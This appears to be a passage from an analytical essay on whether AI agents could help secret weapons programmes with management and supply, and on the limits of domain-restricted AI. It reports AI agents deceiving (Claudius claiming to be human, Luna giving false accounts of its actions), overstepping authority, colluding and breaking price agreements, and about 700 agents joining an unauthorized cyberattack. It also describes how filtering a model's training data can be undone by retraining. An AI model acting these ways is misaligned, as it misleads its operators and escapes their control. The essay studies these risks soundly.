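Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of the company's AI model, Claude, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase the agent, called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. By the end of the second phase, later in 2025, weekly losses were rare, and the agent was also running machines in New York and London.

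Several changes could explain the improvement. Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a web browser for comparing suppliers, a database of customers and orders, and inventory records showing what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, instead of promising a low price and quick delivery. Anthropic counts this rule among its most effective changes and compares it to the procedures that help a firm's employees avoid familiar mistakes. If the rule did help, some of the shop's organizational know-how came from the people who wrote it.

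Adding a second agent as Claudius's manager helped much less. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, whereas the DuPont engineers Groves brought in had different experience from the physicists. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

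Claudius became fairly reliable at finding goods and setting prices for honest customers, but dishonest ones could still fool it. It was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic suspects that many of these errors come from training models to be helpful. Anthropic's employees were only playing, but some of the people who sold nuclear goods to Iran and al-Qaeda could make money by cheating their buyers.

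The models in these experiments are now old. Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, also compares newer models in a simulated version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending machine business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 made the most money, finishing with an average of $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

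These agents could evidently bargain, but real companies that agree on minimum prices risk prosecution. A simulation also includes only the kinds of problems its designers thought of, and no one has to inspect the goods to find out whether they work.

### Hiring people and checking documents

In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. According to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a system error also led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan, and Luna gave false accounts of its actions. An AI system wrote the OECD summary, so it needs some caution.

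Andon Labs supplied the things Luna could not easily have got for itself. The owners provided $100,000 and a three-year lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs. These employees also do the physical work, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. The company's vending machines work similarly. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that people may help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

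Large organizations have tried using AI agents for paperwork. In a May 2026 trial of agents for US federal procurement, three agents reviewed an $8.5 million proposal that the organizers had written for an imaginary government agency. One agent checked it against the purchasing regulations, another against presidential orders and the third for technical quality. They found gaps in the documents on subcontracting, security and costs, and people made all the decisions.

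Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement* presents a trial on one proposal as proof that the method works, but gives no figures for how many problems the agents missed or reported wrongly. It is a commentary by the two heads of the laboratory that ran the trial, one of whom leads Amazon Web Services' AI sales to governments. They concede that the system doesn't tell reviewers how confident to be in a finding and can't yet allow for an agency's own exceptions to the rules. Even a perfect review of this kind would cover only what a supplier has promised in writing, whereas Libya's difficulty was that the rotors for its centrifuges never arrived.

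### Dividing a large project

Agents have done their most impressive organizational work on software, where they can do nearly the whole job on a computer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner chose Rust because it automatically rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He thought a small team would need a year for the move, but he did it in 11 days with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

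Sumner planned the work much as a cautious factory manager would. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, which wrote them down for other agents to follow. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work. Sumner had the model ban the commands responsible and then divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

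He used about 50 workflows in total, which were repeated cycles of writing, reviewing and correcting. At least two agents reviewed each piece of new code. They saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, none of which worked at first. Further rounds got the program running and passing its tests.

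The reviewers found serious errors even though they were copies of the same model as the writers. Each reviewer had one narrow task, and Bun already had tests with about a million checks that didn't depend on any agent's opinion. The shop's manager had no comparable way to check whether a refund was a good idea. These differences may explain why the two cases seem to contradict each other.

Sumner still directed the project. For most of the 11 days he checked the agents' output for problems and had the model change the process when he found one. So the case shows one expert doing the work of a team, not agents managing without an expert. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found an unreleased version of Bun inside it. This supports Sumner's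 claim that the new version is in everyday use, but not his estimate of the time saved.

The agents, like Tupolev's engineers, were also copying a complete working example, and Sumner told them to change as little as possible, for much the same reasons that Stalin had. They didn't have to decide what the program should do or wait for suppliers. A failed attempt wasted only computing time, whereas one in a centrifuge plant can destroy the machine.

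Much larger groups of agents can also share information and pursue a common aim without a human manager. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in a cyber security evaluation at OpenAI had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an unauthorized attack. But these agents, like Sumner's, worked entirely on computers, so the episode provides little evidence of how well agents would coordinate builders, machine shops and deliveries.

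### Knowing how a particular organization works

Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself and could tell the agents what mattered. Most organizations find this harder. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, argues that agents in companies are now limited by a lack of information about how each company does things, rather than by the ability of the models. An agent breaks a local rule, a user corrects it, and then it breaks another. Experienced engineers spend their time supplying the missing background. Bakal compares this to training a new employee, who has to learn the same unwritten rules.

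Bakal's employer, Yahoo, wrote 87 packages of instructions for agents, covering what to do, which tools to use and how to check the result. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. These are the engineers' own estimates, and Bakal has a stake in the system. Other research he cites is mixed. One study found that instruction files cut the time agents took by 28%, while another found that such files made agents less likely to succeed and raised costs by more than 20%.

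If Bakal is right, agents will help most in organizations that already understand their own work well enough to describe it. Iraq's nuclear scientists did not always know what they were supposed to be doing, so their managers would have had few good procedures to give an agent. An agent might have helped them write some, but it could not have settled which of the competing agencies was in charge.

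### Where the bottleneck goes

When agents speed up one part of a job, the other parts limit how fast the whole job gets done. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Both figures could be true if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that each release requires some coding followed by other work, such as testing and approval, and that AI speeds up only the coding, to 2.8 times its old rate. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time. Even instant coding would then raise them by only about 56%. This calculation is simplified, because 180% is the top of a range and programmers may be putting more code into each release. The downloads suggest that demand for new software is a further limit.

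Companies are also using agents more without a matching rise in reported effects on earnings. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Firms that have only just adopted agents may see the benefit later, and some may have spent the savings on the agents.

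*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives the most detailed account of the obstacles to adopting AI. It uses self-directing drones as its main example and describes eight barriers: unsolved technical problems, resistance to change, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, fitting new equipment into existing units, and the need for human approval. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, relies on interviews and his own experience, so he can show that each barrier exists but not how much of the delay it causes.

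AI has made some military work much faster. An official told Steckler's sources that software had increased the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In Steckler's view, the resulting speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran did not bring strategic success. The number of targets had not been the obstacle to achieving American aims.

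In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to deliver several thousand drones within two years, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Officials who worked on it blamed the purchasing arrangements. A committee of the military services chose the drones, and separate offices managed one model and its explosive charge. An AI agent could draft the contracts faster, but merging the two offices would require somebody with authority over both.

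Limits on industrial supply are harder to overcome. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and Steckler expects this dependence to last even in a major war, when political and bureaucratic obstacles would mostly disappear. The growth of AI has made one bottleneck worse, since a shipbuilder he describes has to compete for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who use the same ones in their generators.

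Not every organization faces all these barriers. SpektreWorks, an American company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its attack drone, a copy of the Iranian Shahed, was in combat less than a year later. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, partly because the systems are cheap enough to throw away if they fail. So a small group with a clear task, an example to copy and a willing buyer can move quickly, and governments can relax their rules in an emergency. But SpektreWorks and the Ukrainian manufacturers could legally buy most of what they needed, and a secret nuclear programme cannot.

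### A model of AI and nuclear proliferation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), Allison and Herzog model mathematically what happens if AI speeds up weapons design while the supply of material still limits a programme. They offer the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast.

The model compares two scores. The first measures how well a state can hide a nuclear weapons programme using new technology such as AI and 3D printing. It starts at 20, rises quickly and levels off near a ceiling of 120, which represents material and physical limits. The second measures how well outsiders can detect a programme. It starts at 50 and rises in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. The more the first score exceeds the second, the less likely outsiders are to detect an attempt, though the chance of detection never falls below 10%.

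Allison and Herzog then vary how fast technology improves, how much governments spend on detection, and whether states make more attempts once hiding becomes easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Technology doubles every | Ordinary detection | Better detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Better detection, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
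| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

On these figures, better detection is very effective when progress is slow but makes almost no difference when it is fastest, unless states would otherwise respond by making more attempts.

Most of the numbers behind the table are assumptions. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores, the ceiling and the size of each improvement in detection. They based the rates of technical progress on evidence such as the spread of 3D printing and the time between two OpenAI models, not on measurements of nuclear work. They write that the values for extra attempts rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". The steepness of the detection curve has a firmer basis, because they matched it to the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions.

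The model uses a base rate of 5% a year for attempts, based on about ten capable states each having a 0.5% annual chance of starting a secret programme. As a check, two programmes began and came to light between 1991 and 2024, which gives about 6% a year, but this leaves out any programme that nobody found. The 5% rate implies half an attempt per decade, so with a 10% minimum chance of detection, the model can't produce more than 0.45 undetected attempts per decade unless states start making more of them. Its figure for the fastest progress is 0.40, so that result comes mostly from the assumed number of attempts.

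The ceiling on materials has little effect on the results because it is about twice the highest detection score reached without extra spending. With a ceiling of 50, the states hiding programmes would never overtake the detectors, however good their AI was. The model provides no evidence for which value is more realistic. One of the reported results also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk under the fastest progress, but by their published formula the expected number of undetected attempts should fall by only about 6%.

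The model counts undetected attempts, not finished weapons, which is a larger problem for judging the value of organization. Iraq's programme in the 1980s would count fully because it went largely unnoticed, even though it produced no highly enriched uranium. Allison and Herzog also treat AI as a tool for human designers and leave autonomous systems out. The model therefore can't show whether agents would turn a failing programme into a successful one.

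They answer Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technology. They argue that most states will already have people who can use general-purpose AI because it is so common, just as Ukraine already had drone-racing enthusiasts, who became the core of its military drone operations. This is a fair point about skill with AI, but Ukraine's drone makers could also buy cheap Chinese parts, and no such market exists for enriched uranium.

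### What agents would change in a secret programme

Agents would remove some staffing problems. An organization can run as many copies of an agent as its computers allow, and unlike many workers at Hanford, the copies don't resign. They can also share records. The rules that Sumner worked out in three hours were available to every agent on the project, whereas an engineer who leaves a company takes some of its knowledge with them.

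Agents might also reduce the damage that secrecy does. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secret programmes suffer because their staff are not allowed to talk freely to each other. Agents could pass information between groups of specialists who never meet, and if a programme needed fewer planners and clerks, fewer people would have to be trusted with its secrets. This is probably the strongest reason to think agents could help a badly organized state.

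Sharing everything, however, makes a programme easier to expose. Many people who worked for Khan's network knew only their own part of it, so none of them could have revealed the whole plan. If every agent could read the same records, anyone who obtained those records would learn the programme's whole plan. Agents also leave traces outside the organization, because AI companies, banks and suppliers keep their own records.

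Agents also could not replace most of the workforce. At Hanford they might have taken over some of the calculating, scheduling and ordering, but not the construction work, which employed far more people. Somebody would still have had to provide the land, money and uranium, and sign the contracts. In a secret programme, each of these tasks involves people who might reveal the programme.

Agents probably wouldn't give leaders more honest advice either. Anthropic's two shop agents sometimes spent the night sending each other extravagant congratulations, though the business was little more than a few fridges. Better instructions eventually reduced the problem, but only because people were reading the messages and wanted it to stop. Aum Shinrikyo ignored its own evidence that its first biological product was harmless. An agent reporting the same test results would have made a difference only if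 Asahara had been willing to act on them.

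## What the historical cases imply for an AI restricted to technical subjects

If AI agents could take over some of a programme's management and purchasing, a developer might prefer to build a system that cannot do this work. A domain-restricted AI could answer questions about physics and engineering but few about people, companies or governments. It could help an engineer design a better turbine, but not find a steel supplier or win over the official who issues the permits.

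In 2019, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant made an early case for AI restricted to technical subjects in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine a city that asks an AI to design its public transport and has people check the result. An AI that has learned what people approve of may produce a design that looks good but isn't. A design that looks good is more likely to be good if the AI knows only about transport. They add that a system that models human psychology accurately is close to one that can manipulate people, so a programming mistake in it could do more harm.

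A 2020 proposal known as STEM AI is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The developers would also inspect the model's inner workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The hope was that it could still make valuable discoveries, for example about how proteins fold.

Both proposals were meant to stop an AI from deceiving or harming people itself. The history of weapons programmes is mainly relevant to a separate question, whether somebody could use such a system to build a weapon.

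### An argument in five steps

The historical cases suggest an argument that a domain-restricted AI would be much less useful to a weapons programme than its technical ability implies:

1. Organization and supply limited past programmes more than science did.
2. Those limits were partly a lack of knowledge.
3. A domain-restricted AI lacks the same knowledge.
4. It cannot easily work this knowledge out, and its users cannot easily provide it.
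5. Its technical competence therefore does not become real-world capability unless people supply the rest.

The historical cases support the first two steps fairly well, with some important exceptions. The third and fourth steps depend on how AI systems learn, which cannot be determined from these cases.

### Science can reduce the need for organization

Libya had drawings and centrifuge parts, and Aum Shinrikyo's chemists could read the scientific literature, so neither failed for lack of published science. But in 1944 the lack of a working design held up the plutonium bomb.

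Later programmes rarely lacked basic science, because earlier ones had already done the work and much of it had become public. The record therefore shows what happens when every programme can get roughly the same science. An AI capable of original research might give a programme technical knowledge that nobody else has, and the record provides much less evidence about that case.

A technical advance can also make a programme easier to organize. By Kemp's account, enriching uranium for a bomb took thousands of people at wartime Oak Ridge, but only a few dozen once engineers had developed the centrifuge. Better management alone cannot explain a reduction of that size.

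In the hypothetical 20-stage programme, a new method that removed ten stages would raise the chance of success from 12% to 35% without any improvement in management. An AI restricted to technical subjects could still help in this way, because finding such methods is what it would be for.

Simpler technology was not enough for Iraq and Libya, whose programmes both failed after the centrifuge had made much smaller plants possible. The claim that organization matters more than science is therefore most defensible for badly run programmes using existing technology.

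### Five kinds of missing input

What past programmes lacked falls into five kinds, and the last of them isn't knowledge at all.

| Input | A case where it mattered | Could developers leave it out of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Science | The plutonium bomb in 1944, which needed a new design | Yes, but science is what the system is for |
| Process engineering | Stepnogorsk, where staff with extensive documents took five years | Only partly, because civil industry uses much of it |
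| Current facts about suppliers and stocks | The lists of suppliers that North Korea reportedly received from Khan | Mostly, but users can often look them up |
| Management skill | Tupolev's system for coordinating more than 900 organizations | Doubtful, because so many kinds of text teach it |
| Standing (credit, authority and trust) | Groves's power to put the project's orders first | There is nothing to leave out |

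Standing is the ability to make other people cooperate. The Aluminum Company of America made tubes for Hanford because the government told it to interrupt its work on bombers. Someone who knew everything about the aluminium industry but lacked that authority could not have got the tubes. An AI has standing only if people give it some, as Andon Labs did when it gave the AI managing its shop $100,000 and a lease.

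Where a programme lacked standing, an unrestricted AI would have been little more help than a restricted one. Neither could have decided which of Iraq's competing agencies was in charge. Technical competence is still not enough in such cases, but the restriction is not what holds the programme back.

Facts about suppliers are the easiest to exclude from a model, partly because they go out of date. A model that finished training last year has no data on what a warehouse holds today. Ordinary AI systems get this information by searching the web, so a developer would have to restrict the system's tools as well as its training.

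Some management skill is explicit knowledge, such as methods for drawing up a schedule, and some is judgement. Hymans and Kemp blame some failures on poor research management, but that doesn't mean better advice would have prevented them. General Nie protected China's bomb scientists from political interference, which took political influence as well as an understanding of what scientists need.

### Process engineering is the hard case

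Process engineering turns a result achieved once in a laboratory into reliable production. It is a technical subject, so a system trained on engineering would normally learn it. Many programmes lacked this expertise. Aum's chemists, for example, had made sarin in small amounts, but their plant never reached factory production.

A developer who includes process engineering gives the system some of the knowledge whose absence held those programmes back. Leaving it out would make the system safer but much less useful, because a company that wants to make a new medicine or battery has to solve production problems too. The developer could try to exclude only the processes specific to weapons, but dual-use industries share many of their methods with weapons plants.

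Engineering also includes knowledge about people, because an engineer who knew nothing about how people work in a factory would design a bad one. DuPont's engineers objected to an early reactor design partly because of what the operators would have to do every month.

How much an AI could help with production depends on how much of the skill people can write down. At Stepnogorsk, extensive protocols were not enough. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to a trade such as plumbing, which people learn by watching someone else and making many small mistakes. She expects automated laboratories to take over more of this skilled work over time, but for now experts have to adjust the machines for each new task.

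A reader who had worked with DNA replied that Olvera exaggerates. In this reader's experience, most of the work needs only basic coordination and first-year university knowledge. The reader also argued that Aum was so incompetent that its failure is a poor guide to other groups. Active Site's trial partly supports both the reader and Olvera, since many novices learned to grow cells but very few completed all the core tasks. The trial covered only laboratory work, so it doesn't show how novices would do at production.

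### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They can try to keep the model ignorant of a subject by filtering out text about it beforehand. Filtering is harder to undo than teaching a finished model to refuse questions, because the model never learns the answers.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of pretraining data on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that biology, with no measurable loss of general ability.

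In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a useful comparison for separating process engineering from chemistry. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to using only about 30 times less. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their knowledge of biology suffered slightly, and other subjects showed no noticeable loss.

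Developers can use filtering to separate neighbouring subjects with modest drawbacks, at least in small models. Filtering had a larger effect in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Medicine may be easier to filter than process engineering because it has more of its own vocabulary. Much of the text about running an ordinary chemical plant would also apply to a weapons plant.

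Removing knowledge of people and institutions would be harder still. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. A valve manufacturer's name is a precise fact, but the ability to plan a project or persuade a colleague is much more general, and a model could learn it from novels, news reports or emails.

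A model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Technical writing contains many fragments about institutions, since papers list their authors and funders, and often the makers of their equipment. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who designed them.

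These experiments also removed one subject and kept nearly everything else. Training a system only on science and engineering would exclude most ordinary writing, a far bigger change, and the system might struggle to understand what its users want. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that could only design devices, such as computer programs, along with a theory of each device to help prove that it is safe. Even this system would need a model of the world in which people will use the device, and enough common ground with its users to discuss their requirements.

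A useful technical AI would therefore know something about people. Developers can probably make it ignorant of particular companies and officials, but probably not of how organizations work in general.

### Putting the knowledge back

Users can give a model information that it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the summary of a relevant paper with each question, their filtered models answered well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A manager could similarly give a domain-restricted AI a list of suppliers, a budget and a description of the staff, then ask it for a schedule.

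Anyone who can download a model can also train it further. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences rather than human language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, but training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this further training cost no more than about $80 in computing time.

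Developers can make retraining more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Their billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Nobody has tested this on the protein models, but if the same factor applied, the cost would still be only about $1,600.

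The harder part may be obtaining the right data. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology documents from a larger collection of texts and test questions that had cost more than $200,000 to make. They think that collecting good data for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars. This is an obstacle to restoring rare scientific knowledge, but not to restoring knowledge of business and government, which is widely available in libraries and on websites.

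A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent retraining and monitor what users type, and could offer different versions to different people. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to store sensitive subjects in separate modules, so that one training run produces several versions with different abilities. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, the results closely matched those of filtering. A developer could use this method to reserve the module on companies and institutions for trusted customers, but would have to decide whom to trust.

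Even a perfect restriction on one system would not stop a customer from using another. The customer could take technical questions to the restricted AI and questions about contracts and staffing to an ordinary chatbot, which would not need to be good at physics. At present this combination might not manage a programme well, given how many mistakes the shop agents made, but the protection would then come from the weakness of today's agents, not the restriction.

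Users have to notice what is missing before they can supply it. For example, many people in Active Site's trial never found out that they were using the wrong materials. Leaders who don't understand their programme's problems will also give an AI poor information about them. The restriction should therefore hinder badly run programmes most, but these were already the least likely to succeed.

A competent organization, by contrast, can fill the gaps itself and gains more from technical help. An AI restricted to technical subjects would probably give a well-run state or company most of the benefit of an unrestricted AI.

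### People with experience of war

If a group needs more than technical competence, war is one source of people who can supply the rest. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that fighters in conflict zones learn to use a technology in real conditions and fit it into existing tactics, practical experience that software cannot give them. Fighters may travel to a war to learn, or a government may pass skills to an armed group it supports.

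Kempkey and colleagues' main example is drones. Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. In 2025 journalists reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that this report came after the increase and cannot explain it. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 20 experienced operators and 150 drones to the Syrian rebel group HTS, but the group had been making its own drones since 2019, and the help seems to have played only a modest part.

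The evidence that veterans carry skills home is better than the evidence that those skills change the outcome. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study that found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. Plots that included such veterans were more likely to kill people. This may be because of what the veterans learned, or because the most committed people both go to war and carry out attacks.

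They judge with moderate confidence that experience from conflict zones will probably make attempts at catastrophic terrorism more likely to succeed, but they make no claim about the size of the effect. They write that fighters have so far passed on human skill, not knowledge of AI, and that nobody has observed a group that combines experienced fighters with AI-assisted design.

Filtering an AI's training data would not prevent that combination. A veteran already has the practical experience the AI lacks and may need only its technical knowledge. However, while many fighters can learn to fly drones in a war, they don't learn to run an enrichment plant there. Their experience should therefore matter most for weapons that a group can buy or assemble from civil parts.

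Historical cases cannot show how far excellent technical advice would make up for weak management. The Nth Country physicists stopped at a paper design, and the experts who helped at Stepnogorsk were a small team at one plant. No programme has had an expert adviser available to every member of staff at all hours. Such an adviser might catch many of the errors that poor managers miss, even without any knowledge of management.

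A trial could measure the effect of the restriction directly by giving some teams a restricted AI, others an unrestricted one and the rest none. Modular training could provide two versions of the same model that differ only in their knowledge of people and institutions. If the teams did equally well with either version, the restriction would have little value as a safeguard.

### Cyber operations

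The argument is weakest for attacks on computer systems, because most of the knowledge involved is technical and the attacker needs few materials. The attacker has no equivalent of enriched uranium to produce, and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. Kempkey and colleagues note that AI agents can already find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and carry out intrusions with little human involvement.

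Software failures also set a project back much less. An agent can often test its code within seconds and try again, while a failed centrifuge may take weeks to replace. A poorly managed group can therefore recover from many more of its mistakes when it works on software.

The agents that joined the unauthorized attack METR described did so without a human manager, a factory or a supply chain. They were not restricted to technical subjects, so the episode doesn't show how a system without knowledge of people would behave. But a system trained on engineering would normally learn programming and computer networking, the main skills an intrusion requires.

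Some cyber operations require more than knowledge of computers. Tricking an employee into revealing a password takes knowledge of people, and a criminal who demands a ransom needs a way to collect it. Sabotaging a physical plant requires knowledge of its equipment, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges did. A domain-restricted AI would be less useful for these operations unless its users supplied the missing information.

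An AI restricted to technical subjects could still help with many cyberattacks. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove its knowledge of how to attack software, which overlaps heavily with knowledge of how to find and fix software faults. The AI would then be worse at programming, the work in which AI agents have so far been most useful.
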